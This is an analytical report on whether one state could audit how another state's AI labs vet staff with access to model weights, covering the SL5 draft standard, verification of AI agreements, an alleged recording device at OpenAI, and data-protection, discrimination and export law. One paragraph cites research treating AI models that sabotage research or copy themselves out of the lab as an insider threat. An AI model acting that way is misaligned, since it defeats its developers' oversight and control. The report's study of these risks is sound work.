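# Foreign audit of staff vetting at AI labs: the obstacles and the alternatives

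## How AI labs vet staff and why another state would want proof

Vetting is checking whether a person is trustworthy enough for sensitive access, both before an employer or a government grants that access and at intervals afterwards. Armies and nuclear plants vet their staff. The companies that build the most capable AI models have reason to do the same, since one employee with the right permissions could steal or sabotage a model. In a foreign audit of vetting, one state (the auditing state) would get proof of how an AI lab in another state (the host state) decides whom to trust.

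Governments may one day agree to limit what their AI labs build or release. Each would then want evidence that the others are keeping to the limits and that the others' labs are not losing dangerous models to thieves. Four obstacles make it hard to get such evidence about staff. Data-protection law restricts sending personal records abroad. Anti-discrimination law restricts screening people by national origin, which a foreign state may want to ask about. Governments reserve for themselves the decision to grant a security clearance, which lets a person see classified information. And a list of the people a lab trusts most would help a foreign intelligence service choose whom to recruit. These obstacles may rule out an audit altogether or only some forms of it, depending on what an auditor would need to see, which in turn depends on what vetting consists of.

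### Model weights and the people who can reach them

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT consists mostly of weights, a very large set of numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Producing the weights takes thousands of specialised chips and months of computing, but they can be copied like any other large file. Anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's permission, and can often remove its safeguards with a little more training.

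RUSI's *Personnel Security Needs a Makeover*, from the London defence think tank, defines personnel security as protecting organisations from the harmful actions of trusted insiders. These insiders are difficult to guard against because most technical protection works by separating people who have permission from people who don't, and insiders have permission. An engineer who repairs a failing training run, for example, has to work on the machines that hold the model's weights, and the record of a dishonest session may look much like the record of an honest one.

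Some technical measures do protect against insiders. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, propose keeping weights in isolated enclaves with a physical limit on how fast data can leave, so that even an authorised user could not send a whole model out over the network. But people would still have to carry larger transfers on encrypted physical media, and install and service the equipment that enforces the limit. The limit also does little to protect a training method that can be described in a paragraph.

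Thiergart and colleagues count AI models that try to sabotage research or copy themselves out of the lab as a distinct insider threat, and *I’m Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on insider risk from AI, argues for a machine equivalent of personnel security. Vetting people does nothing about that risk, which grows as labs hand more of their research to models. *I’m Sorry Dave* also describes human insiders as difficult to understand and manage, even after many decades of experience.

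### What a leak would do to an agreement

Suppose two rival states agree not to release any model above a certain capability until it has passed safety tests. One of them has a lab with careless hiring, and a third state's intelligence service recruits an engineer there and obtains the weights of an untested model. The third state is not bound by the agreement and can use the model without testing it. The other signatory has slowed its own labs but still faces the untested model.

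*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) makes the general argument that states may refuse to limit themselves unless they can check on each other, because restraint by one side can leave that side worse off while doing little to reduce the risk. The paper focuses mainly on partners that break the rules, but a partner that keeps the rules and leaks produces much the same result.

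A leak also makes an agreement harder to verify. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that overseeing a model in use requires knowing where all its copies run, and a stolen copy on a third party's chips would not be counted. A state could also pass a model to an ally and report it stolen. Evidence that its lab vetted staff well would not rule this out, but it would make a sudden run of convenient thefts harder to explain.

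The main proposals for verifying AI agreements do not include checks on staff, though they give staff a different role. Scher and Thiergart, who have a US-China agreement in mind, consider three goals: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips are not carrying out a forbidden training run, and confirming that a safety evaluation used the real model. Their methods include having inspectors count chips in data centres, re-running part of a declared computation to see whether the result matches, and using secure hardware that lets two parties test a model without either seeing the other's secrets. They also consider keeping model weights inside known data centres, which they rate as moderately feasible within one to five years, and say that the security would have to hold against insiders.

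Scher and Thiergart use "insiders" chiefly to mean the developer and the country that operates the data centre. If these hosts cheat, a lab's own vetting is no defence, because the lab would be choosing the people who do the cheating. Scher and Thiergart suggest international collaboration on security as a remedy, but they don't set out how a foreign partner would judge the people involved.

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification. One uses security features built into AI chips. Two use external devices: one taps the data passing between chips, and the other uses sensors to measure things such as power use. The remaining three depend on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and ordinary national intelligence work. The layers verify compliance with rules on models, data and code. Baker and colleagues are concerned about theft, so they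 want verification that does not itself expose a lab's secrets and would have both sides vet the monitoring devices, but none of the six layers checks how a lab vets its employees.

Both reports therefore treat staff as witnesses to what a lab does with its chips, and leave it to the lab to judge whether those witnesses might sell the weights. This is reasonable for the problem the reports address, but it hides a tension. Baker and colleagues note that the value of whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. A host state that vets hard for loyalty gets employees who are less likely to sell secrets to a thief, and perhaps also less likely to report their own government's violations to a foreign inspector. An auditing state would want employees who won't sell secrets but will report violations, and a vetting file may not distinguish them from employees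 who would do neither.

### The steps of vetting

The most detailed public model of vetting for AI labs is the SL5 Standard, which Thiergart and colleagues published as a draft, version 0.1, in March 2026. "SL5" stands for Security Level 5, the highest of five levels that researchers at the RAND Corporation defined in 2024. Security at this level could plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The draft describes such an operation as something like a thousand experts working for years with up to a billion dollars. The SL5 Task Force, the group behind the standard, is led by Philip Reiner and Lisa Thiergart, the co-author of the 2024 verification report.

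In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the Institute for Security and Technology describes the taskforce as a project inside a non-profit, with a working group on personnel security. The institute says the best current practice at AI labs falls short of SL5. The draft is therefore a target for 2028 or 2029, and no lab has to adopt it. Thiergart and colleagues thank security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, for contributions, but note that this does not imply endorsement.

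Before vetting anyone, the employer assesses how much harm the holder of each post could do and sets the depth of checking to match. The SL5 draft has five sensitivity levels, from ordinary corporate access at level 1 to the custodians of model weights at level 5, and the lab reviews every post once a year and whenever its duties change significantly. Only people at level 5 may go unescorted into the rooms that house the protected network, and two authorised people must be present there at all times. Everyone else, including people at level 4 and visiting repair technicians, needs an escort.

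The candidate then fills in a disclosure form. Thiergart and colleagues want everyone at all five levels to complete a "Private SF-86". The original SF-86 is the US government's long questionnaire for people who need a security clearance. It covers past addresses and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. The private version would cover similar topics, but the lab could use only sources that are lawful for a private company.

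The lab then checks the form against outside records, such as those of courts, universities and former employers. A discrepancy matters because the missing fact may be a concern in itself and because the candidate left it out. For levels 4 and 5, the draft adds interviews with the candidate and people who know them, to assess character and reliability. Interviews can reveal things that no database holds, such as a grievance or a friendship that the candidate did not think worth mentioning.

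In adjudication, the least mechanical step, someone weighs all this and grants or refuses access. Two careful adjudicators could disagree about a candidate who declared a sister working for a foreign ministry, or about one with a spotless record who omitted a job that lasted three months. US government adjudicators work from the National Security Adjudicative Guidelines. *The Personnel Vetting Process*, a RAND reference sheet for applicants by Walsh, Beaghley and colleagues, cites them as the authority. SL5 has its own criteria, set out in a separate document, the Sensitivity Levels Framework. It also allows provisional access during vetting, provided the lab adds other safeguards in the meantime. An auditor would want to know how many people hold such access, and for how long.

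People who pass vetting sign an access agreement, which is stricter at higher levels. At levels 1 and 2, it is a standard non-disclosure agreement with an acknowledgement that the lab monitors its systems. Level 3 also limits second jobs and requires people to report foreign contacts. Level 4 requires them to give notice of travel as well, and level 5 adds restrictions that continue after they leave the company.

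The lab then monitors staff for as long as they have access. At the lower levels, this consists of periodic criminal-record checks and audits of computer accounts, while at level 5 the lab closely watches what a custodian does on the most restricted systems. The lab can suspend access if warning signs appear. It also rescreens staff every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5, as well as after a move to a more sensitive post or an alert from monitoring. These intervals are similar, so custodians differ from office workers in this scheme mainly in how deep the checks go and how closely the lab watches them afterwards.

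Thiergart and colleagues call the scheme the strongest feasible private approximation of government clearance, but their draft leaves open whether private vetting is enough for SL5 or whether labs will need government help. A company cannot look up what a counter-intelligence service knows about a candidate. The draft also leaves open how to screen non-US citizens and staff in foreign offices to an equivalent standard, and whether the monitoring is feasible under the stricter laws of states such as California and Illinois. Partly for these reasons, it requires two people to authorise critical operations on weights, at least one of them a level 5 custodian. IFP's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a proposal for a national programme to reach the same level, also treats personnel security as one need among several, alongside hardware, software and facilities.

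The SL5 draft expresses doubt that its vetting method is enough against the strongest adversaries. Even perfect proof that a lab follows the draft would therefore not assure an auditing state that the lab's vetting is enough against them.

### The October 2026 arrest at OpenAI

A recent criminal case gives some idea of the threats that vetting and monitoring have to address. On 13 October 2026 the US government announced the arrest of an OpenAI engineer on a charge of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. According to the complaint, as summarised in the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found an audio recorder on 30 September, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The engineer had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 and had no authority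 to use the room.

Prosecutors did not charge the employee with espionage. OpenAI told the Associated Press it had no indication that he improperly accessed or took model weights, source code or customer data (ABC News, *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*, 2026). The complaint does not explain what the recordings were for. After he was released on bond, prosecutors sought to return him to custody. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*, dated 3 December, reported no new charge. No court has ruled on the allegation.

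The complaint does not cover how OpenAI screened the engineer, and a person can pass an honest check and change afterwards, so the case does not prove that OpenAI vets badly. The dates may still be relevant to how often staff should be rescreened. OpenAI believes that someone planted the recorder around 28 September, about fourteen months after the engineer joined. Under the SL5 draft, a weight custodian hired in July 2025 would have been due for rescreening by then, but an employee at level 1 would not. A physical discovery and then camera footage led to the arrest, and these are part of monitoring and building security rather than vetting. Foreign governments and the public learned of the matter because prosecutors unsealed a complaint. If OpenAI had quietly dismissed the employee, another state would have had no regular way to find out.

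### Five depths of disclosure

A lab could show a foreign auditor part of its vetting without showing all of it. For example, an imaginary lab that follows the SL5 draft and has sixty people at level 5 could open its vetting to the auditor at any of five depths.

1. **Written rules.** The lab hands over its vetting policy. The auditor reads that every weight custodian must sit an interview and go through rescreening every 13 months, but has only the lab's word that this happens.
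2. **Totals.** The lab reports that sixty people hold level 5, that it refused seven candidates last year, that three people are working on provisional access and that two rescreenings are overdue.
3. **Samples of files without names.** The auditor picks ten of the sixty vetting files by number and reads them with names and other identifying details blacked out. One shows a large debt, the questions an interviewer asked about it, and the adjudicator's decision to accept a repayment plan.
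4. **Names of cleared staff.** The lab lists the sixty people. The auditor can now compare the list with the log of who entered the protected rooms, or with what its own intelligence service knows about them.
5. **Full files with reasons.** The auditor sees each person's disclosures, the results of the checks, the interview notes and the grounds for the decision, and could adjudicate every case again.

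The steps are roughly in order of increasing intrusion, but they also differ in kind. A list of names contains almost nothing private, but it identifies every person worth recruiting. A file with the name removed may contain many private details about someone the auditor cannot identify. Personal data law and fear of foreign recruiters may therefore rule out different depths of audit, and later sections examine which depth each obstacle blocks.

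## Data-protection law and sending vetting files abroad

Data-protection law covers information about identifiable people. It does not cover a lab's written vetting rules or a statement that sixty people hold level 5 access, although a total of one or two refusals might let colleagues work out who was refused. Difficulties arise when an auditing state wants a list of names or wants to see individual files.

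A US lab might vet a researcher in its London office, a British citizen, for access to its model weights. On her disclosure form she reports a loan of £40,000, treatment for depression and a brother who works in Shanghai. Her file also contains a criminal-record certificate, notes of an interview with a former colleague who thought she resented her managers, and the adjudicator's reasons for clearing her. The London office keeps the file and sends a copy to headquarters in California. A foreign government that has signed an AI agreement with Britain and the United States then asks to see the file.

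### What the London office can collect

The office has to comply with the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), Britain's amended version of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Both versions give extra protection to information that vetting relies on. Article 9 allows an organisation to use information about health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, trade-union membership and sex life only on one of a short list of grounds. Under Article 10, a private employer can process criminal records only where national law authorises it and provides safeguards.

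British law lets the lab ask for a basic certificate, which lists only "unspent" convictions, meaning those recent or serious enough that the person must still declare them. If a court fined the researcher for possessing drugs when she was nineteen, she can lawfully leave the conviction out when she applies for most private jobs. The lab would generally commit an offence if it made her request her own police record and hand it over. The London file will therefore lack old convictions that a US government file would include, and an auditing state that read both could mistake the lab's compliance with British law for carelessness.

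The researcher's consent may not be enough to make the disclosure lawful. Under the GDPR, consent counts only if the person gives it freely, and regulators doubt that an employee can do so when refusing might cost her the job. According to *What are the exceptions?*, guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), an employer relying on consent to send data abroad must also tell her who will receive it, in which country, why and at what risk, and that she can withdraw her consent. A clause in an employment contract agreeing to future audits by unnamed governments would not meet these conditions. If she did withdraw, the auditor would lose her file from the sample. She also can't consent for her brother or her former colleague, whose personal data is in the file too.

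### Grounds for sending the file to another government

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, describes a two-step test in its *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025). The company first needs a lawful reason to disclose the data, and then a permitted ground for sending it out of the country. Under the guidelines, a request from a foreign authority is not enough for either step. They do not bind Britain, but UK law has the same structure.

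For the second step, British ministers can approve a destination if its standard of protection is "not materially lower" than Britain's. They can limit the approval to one recipient or one kind of data, so they could approve a single foreign inspectorate without approving transfers to every company in that country. When Parliament rewrote this test in 2025, it removed public authorities' access to personal data in the destination from the list of things ministers must consider. This omission is relevant when the recipient is itself a public authority. In an opinion on Britain's own standing under EU law, EDPB (2025) noted that the new list lacks important elements of the old one. Most of the 2025 Act's data-protection changes took effect on 5 February 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *Key Data Protection Changes Under The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*.

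Without such an approval, the lab could rely on a binding agreement between public bodies that contains safeguards, or on an exception for important reasons of public interest. Domestic law must recognise that public interest. The ICO says a treaty meets this requirement only if a UK law gives effect to it.

The ICO illustrates the exception with a case similar to a vetting audit. A British financial firm is regulated by both the UK's Financial Conduct Authority and the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC occasionally examines the firm's books, which requires the firm to send personal information to the United States. The firm may do so because British rules already require it to cooperate with overseas regulators, it considers each request separately, and the SEC keeps the material confidential. In a letter to the SEC, the ICO (2020) noted that these requests can concern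 named employees and include some criminal-record data and sensitive data covered by Article 9.

So a foreign agency can already see fairly sensitive information about British staff. AI labs have no similar duty to show their files to foreign inspectors, but Parliament could create one. Under the 2025 Act, ministers can also, with Parliament's approval, make regulations defining when a transfer counts as necessary in the public interest. British data-protection law blocks the transfer of names, samples and full files by default, but the government could remove most of these restrictions through ordinary legislation.

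### Demands from foreign authorities in the EU

If the researcher worked in Paris, Article 48 of the EU's GDPR would also apply. It deals with foreign courts and authorities that order a company in the EU to hand over personal data. EU states can recognise or enforce such an order only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on mutual legal assistance. The European Data Protection Board reads the article as covering requests from national-security agencies as well as from courts and financial regulators, and every way of making data accessible. A lab therefore could not avoid it by inviting inspectors to a reading room in Paris and letting them take nothing away.

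Article 48 does not forbid the company from cooperating voluntarily, but the rest of the GDPR gives it few legal grounds for doing so. The EDPB considers consent usually inappropriate when an authority exercising official powers makes the request, and it rules out the employment contract as a basis. It accepts the company's own legitimate interests only in exceptional circumstances. The public-interest exception mainly suits occasional transfers, but an agreement on AI would probably need yearly audits. A lab might face penalties abroad for refusing a foreign order, and would risk a GDPR fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover if it complied without a valid ground.

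An international agreement can supply the missing legal grounds for disclosing a vetting file and sending it abroad, by making disclosure a legal obligation and including safeguards that justify the transfer. The EDPB would expect those safeguards to include rights the researcher can enforce, limits on passing the data on, extra protection for sensitive data, and independent supervision and redress. It knows of few agreements that let foreign authorities request data directly from private companies. The one it cites, a protocol on electronic evidence of crime, was not yet in force when the board adopted its guidelines in June 2025.

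Britain has no such rule. The government confirmed in 2016 that it would not opt in to Article 48 (LexBlog, *UK relies on EU treaty exception to avoid anti-FISA data transfers clause*, 2016), and the UK version of the regulation has omitted the article since the end of 2020.

Switzerland is outside the EU, but its own data-protection act has broadly similar rules on transfers. A lab with a Zurich office faces a further obstacle. Under the Swiss criminal code, anyone who carries out an official act for a foreign state on Swiss soil without permission can go to prison for up to three years. The offence applies to the inspection itself, whatever the data, so it could stop a foreign official from checking even written rules on the premises. The Swiss government can grant permission, so access could be negotiated.

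An auditing state might instead send its demand to the California headquarters, which already has a copy of the file. Article 48 would then not apply to a Paris office, because the demand would be addressed to a company outside the EU. But the EDPB points out that a European subsidiary still needs a valid ground for sending the file to its parent. The terms of that transfer normally limit what the parent can pass on, so the California copy remains partly subject to European rules.

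### Private vetting files in California

US law poses fewer obstacles. The United States has no general statute against sending private personnel records abroad, and California's consumer privacy law, which has covered employees since 2023, mostly gives them rights to see, correct and delete their data. The state law that matters most for vetting affects what goes into the file.

California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) applies when an employer pays an outside firm to investigate a person's character, reputation or way of life. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* explains that the employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing and obtain written authorisation, and that the candidate may request a copy of the report. The act also bars the firm from reporting most convictions more than seven years old. Most leading US labs have their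 headquarters in California, so these duties affect much of the industry.

Tom Lyons, a former CIA officer who co-founded the 2430 Group to counter economic espionage, argued before the US Senate Judiciary Committee in April 2026 that the act in effect prevents companies from checking employees for foreign influence. In *Written Testimony*, Lyons (2026) said employers should not share a counterintelligence assessment with the candidate. If an investigator found that a candidate's business partner worked for a foreign intelligence service, sharing the report could alert both of them. Lyons wants Congress to override the state law and give technology companies federal authority to check employees for foreign ownership, control or influence.

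ICRAA does not ban such checks, so his argument depends on how far the duty to share a report discourages a company from commissioning one. He gives no example of a company that dropped a check for this reason. An employer that uses its own investigators avoids some of the duties, although a separate provision generally requires it to show candidates the public records it collects about them. Still, the concern is plausible for the few findings that depend on secrecy. It also applies in London, because the GDPR gives the researcher a general right to a copy of her personal data, with exemptions for matters such as national security and confidential references.

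Just Security proposes a narrower override, limited to procedural duties for defined sensitive roles at AI labs. It also suggests that the US government could withhold sensitive counterintelligence findings from the lab and give it only a recommendation on access. In a June 2026 national security memorandum, the Trump administration had already listed help with personnel vetting among the assistance it might offer AI companies.

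Either change might improve vetting, but a foreign audit would be less informative if the government held the findings. If the government told the lab only that a candidate was suitable, an auditor in California could read the lab's complete file and still not learn the reasons for that recommendation. Removing the privacy obstacle this way would move the evidence into government records, which secrecy rules protect.

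### Files that the US government holds

The Privacy Act of 1974 governs records about individuals that federal agencies hold and retrieve by name or number, and it does not bind private labs. An agency needs the person's written consent to disclose a record unless one of the act's exceptions applies. A foreign auditor who wanted names or files from a government vetting database would therefore need either that consent or an exception. The act would not prevent the agency from publishing rules and totals.

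The most useful exception is for a "routine use", a disclosure compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. The agency must first announce the use in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. The Defense Department's standard routine uses have long included disclosure to foreign security and investigative authorities to comply with international agreements. A vetting audit would probably need a new notice, but not necessarily a new statute.

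The act protects only US citizens and lawful permanent residents, though a 2015 law extends some of its remedies to citizens of designated allied countries. If the British researcher's file ended up in a US government database, she would have weaker rights there than an American colleague, even though the UK had applied stricter rules to the same information.

### The US rule on countries of concern

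A newer federal rule distinguishes between allies and rivals. *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (Federal Register, 2025) sets out the Justice Department's restrictions on deals that give certain countries access to Americans' data (28 CFR Part 202). According to *Act before the notice arrives* (Anderson, Lim and Haylamaz, 2026), the rule has been fully effective since 6 October 2025 and names six countries: China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. It also covers companies based in those countries or half-owned by interests there, and people who live there or work for their governments.

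The rule would usually not cover a Chinese vetting audit of a US lab, because the audit would involve too few people and because the rule concerns commercial deals. For most data, the rule applies only when the number of US persons covered over twelve months exceeds a threshold: 10,000 for health or financial data, 1,000 for fingerprints and other biometric data, and 100,000 for combinations of identifiers such as a name linked to a Social Security number. For a mixed collection, the lowest relevant threshold applies. Sixty vetting files would fall far below all of these thresholds. A lab that gave a Chinese auditor files with fingerprints on 5,000 US employees would exceed the biometric threshold, and removing the names would not help, because the rule counts anonymised data too. The British researcher in London would not add to the count, since she is not a US person.

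The rule sets no minimum volume for sensitive data that a seller markets as linked to current or recent US government employees or contractors, which could matter for a lab with defence contracts. But it covers only data brokerage and agreements with vendors, employees or investors. The Federal Register defines data brokerage as a sale, licence or similar commercial transaction. In one of its examples, a US researcher shares bulk genetic data, without payment, with a colleague in a country of concern for a joint paper. This is not data brokerage, but it would be if a university in that country gave the researcher a grant that required the sharing. An unpaid inspection by a foreign government looks more like the joint paper, whereas hiring a Chinese firm to examine bulk records would be a vendor agreement.

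The rule also exempts transactions required or authorised by an international agreement to which the United States is a party. The Federal Register lists existing agreements with China on customs, criminal evidence, tax and scientific cooperation, as well as agreements with Russia, Cuba and Venezuela. Transactions under a treaty on AI could be exempt in the same way.

Lawyers might still advise a lab to refuse until a treaty existed. Deliberate violations of the rule carry up to twenty years in prison, and Anderson and colleagues describe lawsuits in which private plaintiffs use alleged violations to support claims under a wiretapping statute. One suit survived a motion to dismiss in June 2026. The legal risk falls on the lab, so a government that wanted the audit would have to give the lab clear authority.

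### China's approval requirement

If the audit is reciprocal and the United States asks for the file of a researcher in Hangzhou, two Chinese laws from 2021 apply. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law forbids organisations to give personal information stored in mainland China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without approval from the Chinese authorities. Article 36 of the Data Security Law applies the same rule to data in general, which it defines as any record of information.

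The Data Security Law therefore covers more than European privacy law does. If the foreign auditor counted as a law-enforcement body, a Chinese lab would need approval even to hand over its written vetting rules or the number of staff it has cleared. It is uncertain whether an inspectorate under an AI agreement would count, because the articles do not mention treaty inspectors. A lab would be unwise to decide this for itself, since a serious breach can bring a fine of up to five million yuan and the loss of its business licence. Other provisions regulate exports of personal information to any foreign recipient, and generally require the person's separate consent where consent is the legal basis.

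Both laws leave the decision to the state. The authorities handle foreign requests under treaties or reciprocity, and the Personal Information Protection Law allows treaty terms to govern exports. China has given a rival access before. For years it prevented the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board from inspecting Chinese firms that audit companies listed in New York. In a 2020 law, Congress threatened to remove those companies from US exchanges. The two sides signed an agreement in August 2022, and US inspectors examined the firms' working papers in Hong Kong that autumn. Those papers concerned company accounts rather than who can be trusted with secrets, but the case shows that China will lift the requirement when it has enough reason to.

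### How governments have lifted privacy rules by treaty

An AI lab facing a foreign vetting audit would have the same problem airlines had after the attacks of September 2001, when US law required carriers to hand over passenger records and EU law restricted sending them. A 2004 agreement resolved the conflict until 2006, when the EU's Court of Justice annulled the EU decisions behind it because they had the wrong legal basis. The current agreement, from 2012, lets the US Department of Homeland Security receive passengers' names, itineraries, contact details and payment information. The department must mask identifying details after six months. It must also filter out information that suggests someone's religion or health, such as a special meal request, and can use it only in exceptional cases where a life is at risk.

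A second agreement covers bank-transfer data. The US Treasury had secretly obtained records from SWIFT, a Belgian company that carries messages between banks, to trace the financing of terrorism. The European Parliament rejected the first version of the agreement in February 2010 and accepted a revised one that summer. Europol, the EU's police agency, checks whether each US request meets the agreement's conditions before SWIFT sends data. Independent overseers, including one appointed by the EU, monitor the Treasury's searches and can block them. An agreement on vetting could borrow this arrangement by having an official from the host state monitor which files the auditor opens and why.

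These agreements provide for the transfer of far more personal data than a vetting audit would need. A list of sixty cleared employees is shorter than the passenger list of most transatlantic flights. The agreements are weaker precedents for sending full vetting files, because a booking record contains no interview notes or judgements of character. The EU has also made its passenger-data agreements with friendly states, such as the United States, Australia, Canada and Britain, and a rival would find it harder to offer credible safeguards. The agreements with China that the US data rule lists are closer to the case of a rival, but they mostly provide for government channels and requests about particular matters, not for regular inspection of a company's staff.

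In Opinion 1/15 of July 2017, the Court of Justice limited what the EU can concede in agreements with other states. The European Parliament had asked it to review a draft passenger-data agreement with Canada. The court accepted that the EU could send passenger data to Canada in bulk for security purposes, and that Canada could analyse it automatically. But it held that the EU could not conclude the agreement as drafted, because parts of it conflicted with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which ranks above such agreements.

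The judges objected to transferring sensitive data, such as a passenger's religion or health, without a precise and particularly solid justification beyond the general aim of fighting terrorism and serious crime. They wanted a court or independent body to approve most uses of the data after a passenger's arrival, and limits on passing it to other countries. They also wanted Canada to tell passengers when it had used their data, once telling them would no longer endanger an investigation, and an independent authority to supervise the arrangement. The EU and Canada signed a revised agreement in October 2024, more than seven years later. An AI agreement that depended on reading vetting files in Europe could face a similar delay.

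### What remains after a treaty

With a suitable treaty and domestic legislation, data-protection law would probably let an auditing state see a list of names, and should also allow edited samples of files. Sending full files from an EU office would be harder. The lab could remove the record of a researcher's treatment for depression before showing the file to an auditor, but if the adjudicator had spent two pages explaining why the depression was no cause for concern, those pages would have to be removed too, and the auditor would lose part of the reasoning the audit was meant to test. An auditing state could argue that preventing the theft of a dangerous model justifies sending the whole file, but this resembles the general security argument that the court found insufficient to justify transferring sensitive passenger data.

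Which state does the auditing also matters more for vetting files than for totals or written rules. A European court could plausibly accept Canadian supervision and Canadian courts as protection for the researcher. China's main data regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, answers to the Communist Party leadership, and EU judges seem unlikely to treat it as independent. An EU government could not solve this problem by agreeing to overlook it, so it would have to keep the files from Chinese officials and find another way to give them assurance.

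Britain, the United States and China have more freedom. The UK Parliament can change its own data-protection law, although the European Convention on Human Rights would still protect private life and the researcher could take a case to the court in Strasbourg. In the United States, Congress can override the Privacy Act and ICRAA to carry out a treaty, but the constitutional limits are uncertain. In *NASA v. Nelson* (2011), contract employees at a NASA laboratory challenged a background check that asked about drug treatment and sent open-ended questions to referees. The Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that the Constitution protects some privacy of personal information. It upheld the check, partly because the Privacy Act limited disclosure of the answers. A treaty that opened such answers to a foreign government would weaken that part of the reasoning.

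A treaty cannot undo a disclosure. The auditing state might promise to delete a researcher's file within thirty days and to let her sue if it did not, but she would have little chance of finding out whether its officials had kept a note of, say, her debt or her brother's address in Shanghai.

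## Anti-discrimination law and screening by national origin

Even if a treaty let a lab send its vetting files abroad, the files might contain evidence that the lab discriminates by national origin. An auditing state worried about theft will ask how the lab treats employees with ties to particular countries, and it has reason to doubt the vetting if the lab ignores such ties. But US law generally treats keeping Chinese-born engineers away from model weights as discrimination. If the lab told the auditing state in writing that it did this, the engineers' lawyers could ask a court to make the lab produce that answer.

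Data-protection law mainly affects names and files, but anti-discrimination law restricts the screening itself, regardless of who learns about it. A lab's written screening rules can therefore create legal risk. Aggregate figures carry some risk too. If a lab reported that five of the seven candidates it had refused were born in China, a plaintiff could use those figures as a starting point for a discrimination claim.

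### US law on origin and citizenship

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, as amended, forbids employers from rejecting, dismissing or otherwise disadvantaging people because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It covers most private employers with at least fifteen staff. Employees can win by showing that origin was one motivating factor among several. A rule that doesn't mention origin can also be unlawful if it disadvantages one group more than others, unless the employer shows that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Business necessity is not a defence to intentional discrimination, so a lab could not justify a ban on Chinese-born staff by proving that the ban reduced theft.

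Title VII's national security exception lets an employer turn down or remove someone who has not met a requirement for a post, or for entering the premises, if the requirement serves US national security and is part of a security programme under a US statute or executive order. A defence contractor can use this exception when an engineer loses her clearance. A lab probably cannot use it if it follows the SL5 draft by choice or adopts a rule because a foreign government asked for it. The exception also mentions only hiring, dismissal and referral, so it may not protect a lab that keeps an employee in her post but investigates her more often than her colleagues.

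In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing Co.* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that Title VII does not forbid a citizenship requirement as such, because "national origin" means the country a person or her ancestors came from. In 1969 the company had refused to hire Cecilia Espinoza, a Mexican citizen living lawfully in San Antonio, as a seamstress because it hired only US citizens. More than 96% of the employees at its San Antonio division had Mexican ancestry, which made it hard to argue that the company was avoiding people of Mexican origin. The court added that a citizenship rule is unlawful if it has the purpose or effect of discriminating by national origin. Justice Douglas, dissenting, thought that every such rule has that effect, since people born in the United States are citizens from birth.

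Under *Espinoza*, a lab that admits only US citizens to the rooms holding its model weights has a fair defence to a Title VII claim. The defence is weaker if the lab also admits British and Indian citizens but not Chinese citizens, because a court could treat citizenship as a stand-in for national origin.

In 1986 Congress separately restricted discrimination by citizenship status. Section 1324b of the U.S. Code's immigration title, *Unfair immigration-related employment practices*, bars employers with more than three staff from such discrimination in hiring, recruitment for a fee or dismissal. It protects US citizens and nationals, refugees, people with asylum, and permanent residents who apply for citizenship soon after they become eligible. It does not protect people on work visas, who include many AI researchers. An employer may still require citizenship where a law, regulation, executive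 order or government contract demands it. The statute sets penalties of $250 to $2,000 per person for a first order and up to $10,000 for repeated ones, before adjustment for inflation.

### Export rules that depend on nationality

Export law makes labs ask about nationality, which employment law discourages them from using. If an engineer in San Francisco shows controlled technology to a colleague who is a foreign national, US law treats this as an export to the colleague's country. This "deemed export" may need a government licence even though the technology hasn't left the United States. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply this rule to civilian technology with possible military uses, and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) apply a similar one to weapons and related technical data.

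Neither set of rules treats permanent residents, refugees or people with asylum as foreign. Suppose three engineers born in Shanghai apply to a lab. One is now a US citizen, one is a Chinese citizen with a green card, and one is a Chinese citizen on a work visa. Only the engineer on the visa would need a licence to see controlled technology. The lab would break the law if it refused to hire either of the others because of export rules. An auditing state interested in "ties to China" might consider all three equally risky.

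The EAR and the ITAR also differ in how they treat people with more than one nationality. In a review of recent Justice Department settlements, the law firm Hogan Lovells (2024) notes that the EAR considers only a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence. A Chinese national who later became a Canadian citizen would therefore count as Canadian under the EAR, but the ITAR would still take the Chinese nationality into account.

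Companies handle this with a technology control plan, a written procedure that sets out who may access controlled technology and on what conditions. The Commerce Department expects such a plan to cover management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Defence contractors, chip makers and universities have worked this way for decades, according to Just Security. AI labs would have to change one element, the access logs. Other companies log who opened which file, but a model can produce controlled information on request, so a lab would need to log employees' prompts and the models' responses.

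A technology control plan is a promising thing to show an auditor, because companies already write such plans for a government to read. The plan would show a foreign state how the lab limits access and whom it screens, without naming individuals.

### Employers that applied the export rules too broadly

Many employers have concluded that hiring only citizens is the safest way to comply with export law, and the Justice Department has penalised them for it. Honda Aircraft misunderstood the ITAR and the EAR, and in 2015 and 2016 it published at least 25 advertisements for jobs open only to US citizens, or to citizens and permanent residents. It paid $44,626 in a 2019 settlement with the department. General Motors made permanent residents show a foreign passport before they could start work, and in April 2023 it agreed with the department to pay $365,000.

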